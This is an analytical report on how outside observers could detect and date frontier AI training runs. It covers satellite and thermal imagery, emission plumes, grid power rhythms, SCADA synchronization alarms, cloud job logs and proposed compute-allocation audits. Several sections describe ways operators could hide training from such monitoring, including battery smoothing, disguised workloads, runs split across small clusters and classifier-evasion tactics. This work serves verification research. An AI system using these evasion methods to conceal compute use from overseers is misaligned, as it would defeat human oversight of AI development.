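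The April 2025 claim about the steel looks wrong. The images from May and June are much stronger evidence against it than the image of 3 April, because they show builders still working on the foundations, while the April image predates the press release by 18 days. If the metal visible in August is the steel in question, the press release was about four months early. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures."

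The photographs also showed that the site would not be operating by September 2025. But in an April update, Khazna gave December 2026 as the completion date for the first phase. Someone who drew the right conclusion from the 3 April image would have known less than a month before the company's update, and only if the image had been available immediately. High-resolution images often reach free archives late, and a recent one costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars.

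Images were more useful for ruling out Khazna's original date than for estimating a new one. Even if the roof had been complete on 13 November 2025, Epoch AI's 150-day rule would have given a date of mid-April 2026, eight months before the company's revised date. The case shows that an observer needs several images, preferably including some from after the announcement, to test a claim about progress, though one site is not enough to tell how often companies exaggerate.

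### How closely images date an event

Suppose a satellite passes over a site every five days and cloud hides the ground on half the passes. If a builder finishes a roof at a random moment, the next pass is on average 2.5 days away. If the weather on each pass is independent of the last, cloud delays the first clear image by an average of one more pass, or five days, so the mean wait is 7.5 days.

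By the same reasoning, the last clear image before the event is on average 7.5 days old, so the clear images on either side of the event are on average 15 days apart. This is longer than the 10-day average gap between clear images when half the passes are clear, because an event at a random time is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one.

In general, if passes are *d* days apart and each has a probability *p* of being clear, then:

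mean wait = d × (1/p − 1/2)

The mean interval around the event is twice as long. Cloud also tends to come in spells, which lengthens both. The last row of this table assumes that the weather on a pass, clear or cloudy, has an 80% chance of being the same on the next:

| Days between passes | Clear passes | Mean wait (days) | Mean interval around event (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 4.5 | 9 |
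| 5 | 50% | 7.5 | 15 |
| 5 | 25% | 17.5 | 35 |
| 5, cloud in spells | 50% | 15 | 30 |

Some waits are much longer than average. In the five-day case with independent weather, the wait exceeds 10 days a quarter of the time and 20 days about 6% of the time.

These figures apply only to changes that are visible in frequent, low-resolution images, such as cleared land and new roofs. Epoch AI reports that low-resolution images are available roughly every three days, but that high-resolution images are sporadic. Cooling fans are visible only in high-resolution images, so it is usually much less certain when a building started operating than when it got its roof.

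Epoch AI had only seven high-resolution images of the Horinger campus by August 2026, which left large gaps in its coverage. Part of its evidence that buildings were operating was coloured fringes around the cooling fans. These fringes appear when the blades are turning, because a satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments. Epoch AI also looked for condensed vapour above the towers and cars parked outside.

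| Horinger building | Last image before operation | First image of operation | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building 1 | 24 February 2025 | 11 June 2025 | 107 |
| Building 4 | 5 March 2026 | 12 May 2026 | 68 |
| Building 5 | 12 May 2026 | 18 August 2026 | 98 |

Epoch AI records each start on the date of the later image. Building 1 could have started at almost any time in the preceding three and a half months, and a 90-day training run could have begun and finished in that gap.

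More images would help, but analysts can also misread the ones they have. Epoch AI first said a 26 September 2025 image of Abilene showed two buildings that were probably in full operation. It now dates the second building to 24 December, 89 days later, partly because the building looked finished in a January image but not in September.

Publication adds a further delay for anyone who relies on the database. On 28 October 2026, Epoch AI raised its figure for Abilene to include two buildings that it dates to 10 September, according to its *AI data centers updates*. The evidence was a statement on an Oracle earnings call, so anyone who listened to the call could have known 48 days earlier.

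Aircraft and drones can avoid some of these gaps, since the observer chooses the day and can sometimes fly below the cloud. They also give finer detail and a view from the side. In spring 2025, a chartered flight over xAI's Colossus site in Memphis found 35 gas turbines, though the company had been offered permits for only 15. But *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that aerial surveillance needs access to the airspace, which a state can refuse. Satellites don't need that access, so they are more dependable when the rival is a foreign government.

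### Heat and exhaust

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that warm surfaces emit day and night, so in principle it can show whether the equipment in a photograph is in use. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because the chips and their cooling run constantly.

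The British company SatVu sells thermal images with 3.5-meter pixels, which should be sharp enough to distinguish a data hall from its cooling equipment and substation. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that such images can reveal the start of operation "days or weeks before public announcements" and that the heat shifts with the workload. These are a vendor's claims to investors, and its example is a single picture of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. One picture can show which equipment was warm, but not how precisely SatVu can date a start or measure a change.

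SatVu's satellites have also spent little time in orbit. Its first, HotSat-1, launched in June 2023 and worked only until December, according to ESA's *About HotSat-1*. The company launched HotSat-2 on 30 March 2026 and released the first images in May. They show a refinery in Cuba, a site in India and a gas plant in Australia, but no data center.

SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) stresses that the satellite photographed the Cuban refinery two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude. This supports the idea that heat can reveal activity before an official statement. However, SatVu published the picture ten days after the announcement. A paying customer might have received it sooner.

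Monitoring is also limited by how often the satellites can return. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports a goal of 20 visits a day, which would require a full constellation. SatVu had one working satellite in spring 2026, planned another for later that year and wants at least eight. Thermal cameras can work at night, unlike ordinary ones, but cloud blocks both, so SatVu's claim that its monitoring works regardless of weather is too strong.

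Frequent, clear thermal images could probably narrow the estimate of when a building starts operating from a range of months to one of days or weeks. The heat might come from a test, however, since engineers often check new cooling systems with electric heaters before the servers arrive. An analyst would want to see the heat persist over several images before concluding that the chips were running.

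A change in load is harder to detect. Epoch AI estimates that data centers typically average 60 to 80% of their capacity, so an observer might need to tell a building at 60% from the same building at 80%. Sun, wind and air temperature also affect how hot a roof or chiller gets. A large drop, such as half of a campus going cold, should be visible in repeated images, but SatVu has not published a test of smaller changes at an AI data center. The Federation of American Scientists lists thermal imaging as a subject for future research.

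Heat almost certainly cannot show what kind of work the chips are doing. Pretraining, serving customers and mining bitcoin all produce the same amount of heat for the same power. Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely even to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers. Heat is therefore only evidence of computing capacity, though it is stronger evidence than a finished building alone.

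Exhaust from an on-site power plant can give similar evidence. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, used NASA's TEMPO instrument, which measures air pollution over North America every hour. They averaged its readings over two-week periods, corrected for wind direction and subtracted the pollution normally present around Memphis. The gas plant that supplies xAI's Colossus 2 started running its turbines in late 2025, and the researchers first detected its plume that December.

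The pollution rose more slowly than the number of turbines, which suggests that the company was using only part of the installed fleet. A photograph of the turbines could not show this. But the error on a single two-week estimate is about a quarter of the average emissions after February 2026, so a moderate change in load between consecutive estimates could be noise.

The method also worked only because the plant emitted so much. Its average emissions after February were about 19 times the level expected under the permit for its permanent turbines, most of which had not yet replaced the temporary ones. Gauld and colleagues say that TEMPO could not have detected the plant at the permitted level. A cleaner plant could therefore power a data center of the same size without being detected this way.

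### Sites below ten megawatts

A frontier training cluster is easy to see from space. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centers down to about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. Data centers above that size tend to have large cooling towers or chiller plants, which are unusual on a building with such a small footprint. The cooling equipment at smaller ones looks much like that of a hospital or an office.

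The 10-megawatt figure rests on thin evidence from one openly published image classifier. The classifier recognised every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, at 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to set the limit precisely, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort or an intelligence agency's methods might find smaller sites. Finding a data center in a whole country is also harder than recognising one in a picture. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, most of which may not be training AI.

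Many frontier AI chips have not been traced to a facility. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI figures for 20.2 million of these chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to an owner but only 15% to a particular facility. Of the 4.5 million without a named owner, it attributed 1.1 million to China as a whole and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. The 15% is out of date, because Epoch AI later estimated its coverage at 45%. Most of the missing sites are probably ordinary data centers that nobody has catalogued yet.

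How much warning construction images give depends on the size of the run. At 40% utilization, 10,000 H100s would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, a tenth of the frontier run in the worked example above. A frontier pretraining run needs a site well above the detection limit, and construction images should reveal it months or years before it opens. A smaller pretraining run, or a post-training run on an existing model, could take place at a site analysts haven't identified, in which case images would give no warning.

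Images of construction also don't help when a company starts its next run at a site it finished a year earlier, because the buildings will look the same from above before and after the run starts.

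## Electricity use measured in real time

When a training run starts, a data center's power use changes but its appearance does not. Detailed power readings can therefore be evidence of activity, while permits and photographs almost never are. The best readings could date the start of a large job to within minutes, but few people outside the owner and the electricity companies see them.

### Why the chips change power together

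In pretraining, each group of chips processes a share of a batch of data and calculates how the weights should change. The chips then exchange these results so that every copy of the model gets the same update. Each round is called an iteration, and no chip can start the next one until the slowest has finished.

Chips draw close to full power while they compute and much less while they wait for the exchange. Because they all wait at the same time, the dips add up across the cluster. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters*, estimate the size of the swing for Nvidia's H100, which draws up to 700 watts when busy and about 100 when idle. They assume losses of 10% between the grid and the chips, which make the swing larger from the grid's side:

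100,000 chips × (700 − 100) watts ÷ 0.9 = 66.7 megawatts

The cluster would alternate between 11.1 and 77.8 megawatts once per iteration, or every 1 to 10 seconds. This swing is an upper limit. In practice, chips use more than idle power during the exchange, iterations vary a little in length, and some clusters have equipment that smooths the changes in power.

Actual swings in power draw are still large. Meta's developers saw sudden changes of tens of megawatts while training Llama 3.1 405B, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) puts the drop in an H100's power draw during a data exchange at 80%, so a job on 50,000 GPUs might fall from 35 to 7 megawatts. At larger sites the swings can reach hundreds of megawatts, according to *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training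 Data Centers* (2026).

Checkpoints cause longer drops, because the chips may have to wait while the software saves the weights. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports the power use of one eight-GPU server during the training of OLMo 2 7B, a small open model. The GPUs averaged more than 600 watts during training and just over 100 watts during checkpoints. Power also rose sharply when the run began. The developers have since improved their checkpointing, so the dips in later runs may be smaller.

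A fault can stop a job even more abruptly, because the other chips can't continue without the failed chip's results. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) shows a power trace for a 40-megawatt cluster in which a fault cut consumption at up to 193.7 megawatts a second. At that rate, the cluster would lose all its load in about a fifth of a second.

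### Training and inference at the meter

Inference lacks this shared rhythm. Chips serving different users don't need to exchange updates, and they start and finish requests all the time, which spreads the changes in power over many frequencies. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) adds that inference may use fewer synchronized servers, which makes its power swings smaller. Baker and colleagues therefore list power draw among the measurements that might distinguish AI development from deployment.

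In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a single meter at the entrance to a data center could detect AI training. Their method divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency. It then searches for one strong frequency that shifts only slightly from piece to piece. Some shift is normal because overheating chips and congested networks can change the length of a training iteration.

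The method detected at least 96% of the training samples and raised false alarms on 1% of the samples where inference replaced the main training run. A simpler test for a fixed frequency found 98% of the runs when the rhythm was steady, but only 23% when it drifted by 0.4 cycles per second. The meter had to take at least two readings a second because most iterations in the test lasted 0.7 to 2 seconds.

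All of these readings came from a simulation. Kimpson and colleagues made the simulated inference deliberately noisy, which should make the test harder, but real inference may contain regular cycles that their model leaves out. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate means about three false alarms a day. An observer would therefore want to see the rhythm in most periods over many hours.

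A regular cycle in power use doesn't prove that a model is being pretrained, because the controllers that manage a chip's power can also produce one, as can fine-tuning, a short form of post-training. Kimpson and colleagues give overlapping ranges of 0.3 to 0.7 cycles per second for fine-tuning and 0.5 to 1.5 for full training. Reinforcement learning is probably harder to detect than pretraining, because much of it consists of generating attempts, which is a form of inference.

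Sensors nearer the chips have also identified training accurately in tests. Kimpson and colleagues cite Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), who separated training from other work with 97% accuracy using a probe on a GPU's power cables, and Rahman and Tajdari (2026), who identified training with 98.2% accuracy from readings the chips record once a second. Both methods need access inside the building. An operator who wants to hide a run can weaken the pattern, though this often reduces efficiency.

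### An alarm for several substations

Grid operators already collect power readings from substations through a monitoring system called SCADA. In *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (September 2026), Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues proposed using these readings to detect when several data centers change their power use at the same time.

The method first removes slow changes, such as those caused by weather, by subtracting the average of each substation's last 30 one-second readings from its current reading. It then divides this difference by its usual size at that substation, so that large sites don't mask small ones.

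Next, it takes the last 30 of these values from every substation and calculates how closely each pair moves together. The results form a covariance matrix, a table with one row and one column per substation, which the method updates every second. The eigenvalues of the matrix show how much of the total variation belongs to each of several independent patterns of movement. The Synchronization Index is the share of the largest pattern:

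Synchronization Index = largest eigenvalue ÷ sum of all eigenvalues

If *N* substations vary independently and by the same amount, the patterns have equal shares and the index is 1/*N*. If the substations move in perfect step, it is 1. If every pair has the same correlation *ρ*, it is:

(1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*) ÷ *N*

For three sites with pairwise correlation 0.8, the index is 0.87, compared with 0.33 under independence.

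One high value could occur by chance, so the alarm uses a cumulative sum. Every second, it adds the amount by which the index exceeds a baseline plus an allowance. If the index is below that level, the sum shrinks, but never below zero. The alarm sounds when the sum passes a threshold.

Suppose the baseline is 0.45, the allowance 0.15 and the threshold 2. An index of 0.87 adds about 0.27 to the sum each second, so the sum is about 1.9 after seven readings and passes the threshold on the eighth, triggering the alarm. The real delay would be longer because most of the 30-second window still consists of earlier readings when the sites first synchronize, so the index takes time to climb to 0.87.

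Chaudhary and colleagues tested the method on a simulated New England grid with three data centers of 200 to 250 megawatts each. During the 800-second simulation, the data centers averaged 0.3 iterations a second. A shared 20-second cooling cycle raised the normal index from 0.33 to about 0.52, so the researchers set the baseline at 0.516, with an allowance of 0.05 and a threshold of 1.

| Measure | Result |
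|---|---|
| Windows during synchronized episodes that raised an alarm | 52.0% of 102 |
| Normal windows that raised an alarm | 20.8% of 668 |
| Separate episodes detected | 5 of 13 |
| Chance that an episode window has a higher index than a normal one | 85.1% |
| Average delay | 1.8 seconds |

These results imply about 53 correct alarm windows and 139 false ones, so only 28% of the alarms were right. The index separates windows inside episodes from those outside better than the alarm does, but this comparison isn't fully independent because the researchers used the same correlation matrix to calculate the index and to identify episodes. They counted a window as part of an episode if any two sites had a correlation above 0.6.

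The 1.8-second delay is also doubtful as a guide to practice. The highest index in any episode was 0.773, which adds about 0.21 a second at the study's settings. At that rate, the sum would need five readings to rise from zero past the threshold, so it had probably begun to build up before some of the episodes officially started.

Even a perfect version of this alarm would not reveal the first day of a run. The simulated data centers were training the whole time, and the episodes were short periods, with a median length of 5 seconds, when their power use happened to line up. There were 13 episodes in 800 seconds, a rate of about 1,400 a day. An observer might be able to tell from a log of these alarms that synchronized work continued for weeks.

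One-second readings also miss fast iterations. If an iteration lasts exactly one second, every reading falls at the same point in it, so the power looks constant. The method therefore works better for slow iterations and for power drops that last several seconds.

### One run at several sites

Developers can spread a run over several sites by giving each site part of every batch. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that Google divided the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings in this way, and that Nvidia tested the approach on two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. The article also works out the requirements for a 10-gigawatt run at 23 sites, which would exchange updates about every 5 seconds. A signal would take only 24 milliseconds to cross the 4,800-kilometer network, so the sites' changes in power would look simultaneous in measurements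 taken once a second.

Spreading a run across several sites makes the swing in power use at each site smaller. If four sites equally share a run with a total swing of 60 megawatts, each has a swing of 15. An observer who can add the sites' readings together recovers the full 60, because power use at the four sites rises and falls together. Swings from four unrelated 15-megawatt jobs would partly cancel out, typically leaving a combined swing of about 30.

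The Synchronization Index can still rise when the signal at each site is weak. The next table starts with three sites whose pairwise correlation is 0.8, then divides the same run among more sites without changing the random variation at each one:

| Sites | Swing at each site | Correlation | Index | Index if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
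| 12 | 25% | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

Six sites would still stand out clearly, but twelve might not, because a 30-second window contains so few readings that chance alone pushes the index well above its theoretical minimum. A longer window would help, and a run that lasts months leaves plenty of time for one. Access to the readings is the harder problem, because different utilities may serve the sites and there may be no single company that holds them all.

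The exchange between sites may also have little visible effect on electricity use. Epoch AI allows 250 milliseconds for it in each 5-second round, and part of it can happen while the chips are still computing. Training methods with less frequent exchanges would weaken the shared rhythm further.

A shared rhythm does not always mean a single run, either. Le Roux Tardif (2026), in *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?*, argues that separate jobs at one site can synchronize if they share a limit on total power. When demand reaches the limit, the control system slows the chips, which changes the timing of every job. In his model, a fast control system drives the jobs out of sync, but a delay of more than half an iteration can synchronize them. He has no measurements from a real facility. The effect requires shared power or cooling, so it is less likely to explain a rhythm that appears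 at sites far apart.

Power readings stop being useful when a training run is split among enough small clusters. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers a secret run on tens of thousands of them. A cluster of 16 H100s, for example, draws only about 11 kilowatts. To find such a network, MIRI relies instead on chip tracking, whistleblowers and inspections.

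### Equipment that smooths the load

Rapid swings in power demand can damage generators and destabilize the grid, so developers have good reasons to remove them. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards, has issued an alert about large computing loads, and some utilities limit how quickly a data center may change its demand. Equipment that smooths out these swings also removes much of the evidence of training.

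One approach is to give the chips extra work during the dips. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that does this on a large training cluster and reports that the training-related pulses were "completely mitigated". The extra work wastes electricity. Batteries avoid most of that waste by charging when the chips use less power and discharging when they use more. Jensen and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt prototype for a single rack.

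The control rule in *EasyRider* makes it possible to estimate how much of a regular swing would remain visible from the grid. If *β* is the permitted change per second as a share of maximum power, and *T* is the time between dips in seconds, then:

share remaining = *β* ÷ √(*β*² + (2π/*T*)²)

In the 40-megawatt example, Jensen and colleagues limit the change to 2 megawatts a second, so *β* is 0.05. About 0.8% of the swing remains if the dips come every second, and 8% if they come every 10 seconds. The main wave in the 100,000-chip model is about 50 megawatts from peak to trough. This smoothing would reduce it to 0.4 megawatts if each iteration takes one second and 4 megawatts if each takes ten.

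A sensitive meter might still detect a swing of that size, but Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough battery would erase it. Unlike a grid operator whose meter is outside, an inspector with access to the building could avoid this problem by measuring between the batteries and the chips, where the swings are still full size.

Smoothing does much less to hide changes that last for hours. The chips in the 100,000-chip model draw about 64 megawatts on average during training and 11 when idle. Hiding a three-day pause would take almost 4 gigawatt-hours of storage, far more than a system designed for swings of seconds or minutes would have. As smoothing spreads, average power draw may become more useful than the rhythm of its swings, although it is much weaker evidence of what the chips are doing.

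### Dating a start, a pause and an end

To date a run, an observer has to connect many short detections into a history of one job:

| Event | What the readings would show | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A steady rhythm appears across most of the site and lasts for days | A long test or experiment |
| Pause | The rhythm stops for hours or days, then returns at a similar speed | One job ended and a similar one began |
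| End | The rhythm stops and doesn't return | A long pause, a move to another site or new smoothing equipment |

The start of the main run is hard to identify because developers also train many experimental models. Morrison and colleagues count 813 development runs for a family of small models, besides the final ones. Most experiments use fewer chips or finish sooner than the main run, so an observer could count a rhythm as the main run only if it involves most of the site's power and lasts for, say, a week. The observer would then recognize the run seven days late but could use the earlier readings to date its start to within minutes. For a 90-day run, the lead time would be −7 days to the start and 83 days to the end.

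That date could still be wrong. If the engineers discard the weights after ten days and start again with the same settings, the readings will look like a brief interruption rather than a new run. A change in rhythm doesn't prove that a new run has started either. The length of an iteration depends on the model, the hardware and the batch size, and a developer can change the batch size during a run.

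An observer can tell that a training run has ended only in hindsight. One who declares a run over after three days of low power use will be wrong whenever a pause lasts longer, as OpenAI's two-week pause did. Waiting more than two weeks would avoid that mistake, but by then the rival might already have released the model. The owner may also give the chips to another job the day the run ends, and then total power use would hardly change.

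The name of the model has to come from a source other than electricity data. A statement that a company has begun training a particular model, combined with a new rhythm in electricity use at one of its sites in the same week, would be much stronger evidence than either alone.

### Who can see the readings

| Readings | Who has them for a single site | What others can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Every second | The owner, and often the utility or grid operator | Nothing, unless a regulator or an agreement requires disclosure |
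| Every hour | The owner and the utility | Totals for large grid areas, often within a day |
| Every month | The owner and the utility | Totals by state and type of customer, about two months later |

Hourly readings from a single site could date a large change in load to the hour. They can't show individual training iterations, so the observer would need further evidence to rule out other computing work. Public totals cover far too much demand to reveal such a change. The 64 megawatts in the model is less than a thousandth of the record demand in Texas, and ordinary changes in demand caused by the weather would hide it.

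Monthly readings are even less useful. Suppose the chips in the model use 30 gigawatt-hours in a 30-day month. If they went straight from idle to training, the run began around the 13th. But the same total could also come from a whole month of inference at 42 megawatts. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests looking for consumption above the level an operator has reported. A monthly total could reveal such an excess, but not what the chips had done.

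A government can usually require its own utilities to hand over detailed readings, so its regulators could have much better evidence about a domestic developer than a foreign government could. Those readings may cover only part of a site's electricity use if the site has its own power plant. A foreign government would need an agreement, a leak or an intelligence operation to get the readings, and would otherwise have to rely on substitutes such as thermal images.

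In principle, someone elsewhere on the same grid could detect a very large swing in a site's power use without access to its meter. In 2019, a steam turbine in Florida caused a 200-megawatt oscillation that repeated every 4 seconds. Chaudhary and colleagues report that it reached New England at 50 megawatts and lasted 18 minutes. A training cluster whose power use rose and fell at a similar rhythm might have a similar effect if that rhythm matched one of the grid's natural frequencies.

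This would be an unreliable way to watch a rival. In the model, changing the length of an iteration by less than a second reduces the disturbance more than sevenfold, and a grid operator that noticed the problem would have good reason to ask for that change. Krajacic and colleagues also find that two data centers in the same area roughly double the oscillation if they swing together and almost cancel it if they swing in opposition. The method also doesn't work between separate grids, so an observer in New England or China could not use it to detect a run in Texas.

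## Usage records held by cloud providers and developers

The software that runs a cluster logs when each job starts, how many chips it uses and when it stops, so the company operating the cluster does not have to infer a training run from heat or electricity use. The best records date a run to the second. A rival normally sees none of this, and anything it does receive will probably be a summary that arrives weeks or months later.

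### What the records contain

Cloud providers keep detailed records of hardware use so that they can bill customers and keep the hardware working. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists what providers collect, based on privacy policies and six interviews with commercial providers. Billing systems record which hardware each customer rents and for how many hours. Monitoring systems record power use, traffic between machines and, at some providers, how busy each chip is. Providers do not normally inspect a customer's code, data or training settings.

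| Record | When it exists | How closely it dates a run |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation | Before the run | Gives the days on which the customer may use the chips |
| Job log | From the first job onward | Start, interruptions and end, to the second |
| Chip utilization and network traffic | During the run | Start, interruptions and end, to within seconds or minutes |
| On-demand billing record | During the rental | Start and end of the rental, to within a second to an hour; interruptions only if the customer gives up the chips |
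| Total chip-hours (chips × hours) | After the month or quarter ends | Shows only that the chips were in use during the period |

A short reservation can date a future run quite well. Suppose a customer signs a contract on 1 December 2026 reserving 100,000 chips for the 120 days from 1 March to 28 June 2027. If the customer plans a 90-day run, it has to start between 1 and 31 March, so the provider has 90 to 120 days' notice. But a reservation is still capacity evidence, because the customer might use the chips to serve its own users. Longer contracts are much less informative about timing. Google's rental agreement with xAI, for example, lasts almost three years, long enough for several runs.

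A job log is evidence of activity, but it covers far more than the main training run. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) describes a published log from the Shanghai AI Lab with 880,000 jobs from March to August 2023, or about 4,800 a day, including pretraining, fine-tuning and inference. To find the main run, an analyst would look for the few jobs that occupy most of the cluster for a long time.

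One training run can appear as many entries in a job log, because a job that fails and restarts usually gets a new entry. If the log records which checkpoint each job loaded, an analyst can tell a resumed run from one that started over with fresh weights. Power readings can't reveal that difference. However, a customer that rents whole machines often manages its own jobs, so the customer holds the job log and the provider has only billing and monitoring data.

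A provider that doesn't know what a customer's chips are doing can still calculate the largest training run they could have completed. At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s perform about 4.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 120 days. Heim and colleagues note that a customer could use that much computing for one large run, several small ones or serving users. A customer could also train for 30 days with each of three providers, moving the weights from one to the next. Each provider would see a third of the operations but the full number of chips, so Heim and colleagues recommend that providers track the rate of computing as well as the total.

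### Telling training from other work

The simplest way to identify a large training run is by its scale. A customer that rents tens of thousands of chips on one fast network is much more likely to be training a large model. Heim and colleagues also expect such a run to keep the chips busy fairly constantly, produce regular patterns of traffic between them and exchange little data with the internet. Serving a model to users requires a steady exchange with the internet, so its traffic should look different.

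Automated classifiers can use these differences. Heim and colleagues cite one that identified AI workloads with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using data on more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing center. They doubt the result would carry over to commercial clusters, where hardware and software vary more. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if every alarm went to a regulator.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) is the most thorough test so far. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips report once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. Their data came from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. In 421 of these runs, they tried to disguise training, for example by mixing it with inference, slowing the chips or imitating cryptocurrency mining.

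| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All runs, judged in 30-second samples | 98.2% |
| Disguises that the classifier had not seen before, on average | 95.2% |
| The same, including disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier | 92.2% |
| Unfamiliar disguises on several chips at once | 99.6–100% |
| Hardest disguise, on average | 42.6% |

The classifier was almost as accurate with five-second samples, so in principle it could recognise the start of training within seconds. The hardest disguise to detect was a light form of fine-tuning that changes few weights, mixed with a lot of inference. This makes small post-training runs harder to detect, but it matters less for pretraining, which has to change all the weights.

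Some attackers in the test had a copy of an earlier classifier. They trained only while the classifier's estimated probability of training was below 30%, and switched to other work when the estimate rose. Such tactics evaded that classifier up to 94% of the time. After Rahman and Tajdari trained a new version on examples of the same tactics, it detected all of them.

The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the samples that contained no training. If these errors were spread evenly, it would flag about 3,000 chips at any moment on a cluster of 100,000 chips doing no training. During a pretraining run, it would flag nearly all the chips at once, so the two cases would be easy to tell apart. But the errors may not be spread evenly, because if the classifier mistakes a type of inference for training on one chip, it could make the same mistake on every chip doing the same work.

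The study's main weakness is its scale. Rahman and Tajdari tested single machines with at most eight chips, and they did not test inference that serves many users at once, the work a provider would most often have to distinguish from training. They expect training across many machines to remain easy to recognise because the chips have to communicate so much. That seems likely, but nobody has shown it for a frontier cluster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that accuracy falls when a customer divides training among several providers.

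Disguising a run also slows it down. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found that four disguises reduced training speed on a single H200 chip by 28 to 69%. If a whole cluster slowed by the same amount, a 90-day run would take between 125 and 293 days. That delay would set back a developer in a race and give an observer who saw through the disguise more time to react.

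### How reporting delays use up the warning

A rival that depends on published reports has to wait for the reporting period to end, and then for the company to prepare and publish the report:

delay after the start = days left in the period + publication lag

Suppose a 60-day run begins on day 45 of a 90-day quarter, and the report appears 30 days after the quarter ends. The run ends on day 105, and the report appears on day 120. The rival learns of the run 75 days after it starts and 15 days after it ends, even if the company's own log recorded the start to the second.

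Weekly reports shorten the delay, especially if the company publishes them quickly. In each row below, the 60-day run begins midway through a reporting period:

| Reports | Publication lag (days) | Delay after the start (days) | Lead time to the end (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 30 | 75 | −15 |
| Quarterly | 2 | 47 | 13 |
| Every two weeks | 2 | 9 | 51 |
| Weekly | 30 | 33.5 | 26.5 |
| Weekly | 2 | 5.5 | 54.5 |

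Even the fastest of these schedules would be slightly too slow for a government that needs 60 days to react. For quarterly reports with a 30-day lag, the delay ranges from 30 to 120 days, depending on when in the quarter the run begins. A run that starts on the last day of the quarter appears in a report a month later, but a reader could easily miss it because the report covers only one day of its computing.

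In the quarterly example, the first report covers 45 of the run's 60 days. The other 15 days fall in the next quarter and appear in a report on day 210, so the reports don't show the run's full size until 105 days after it ends.

Like a monthly electricity total, a quarterly total of chip-hours leaves the start date unclear, because 100,000 chips working for the last 45 days use as many chip-hours as 50,000 working for the whole quarter. Publishing the start date would remove this uncertainty, but the report would still arrive after the run had ended.

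### Verified compute allocation disclosures

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, proposed that AI companies regularly report how they use their chips. Companies would state how much of their computing goes to uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and outside auditors would check the figures. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) presents this as a first step toward slowing frontier AI development.

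*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a companion proposal by Dean and Larsen (2026), describes the method in more detail. A company would log every workload with its chip type, chip-hours and time window. For research jobs, the log would also include the owner, code, datasets and links to any other jobs they started. For inference, it would record the model, the number of tokens (pieces of text a model processes) and whether the output later became training data.

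The company would then convert the chip-hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. Staff and AI systems would sort the workloads by whether they help make AI more capable. This "capabilities" category would include training, experiments, data preparation and any internal use of models for those purposes, as well as research that improves both safety and capabilities. The company would also estimate how much of its computing capacity was idle, for example because new racks were not yet in use.

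Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the results every two weeks. In their example, 64% of a company's computing goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers and 7% is idle, with smaller shares for other uses. The report would also explain the methods, list discrepancies the auditor could not resolve and estimate the error.

Lifland says the auditors would have to check that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims and that there are no others. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure.

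This estimate is for a proposed system, so it needs testing. An error of that size would still leave room for a large run. If the 6% applies to all of a developer's computing, a developer with the equivalent of 1 million H100s could misreport 60,000 of them. Over 90 days at 40% utilization, those 60,000 would perform 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations, more than half the total for the frontier run in the worked example.

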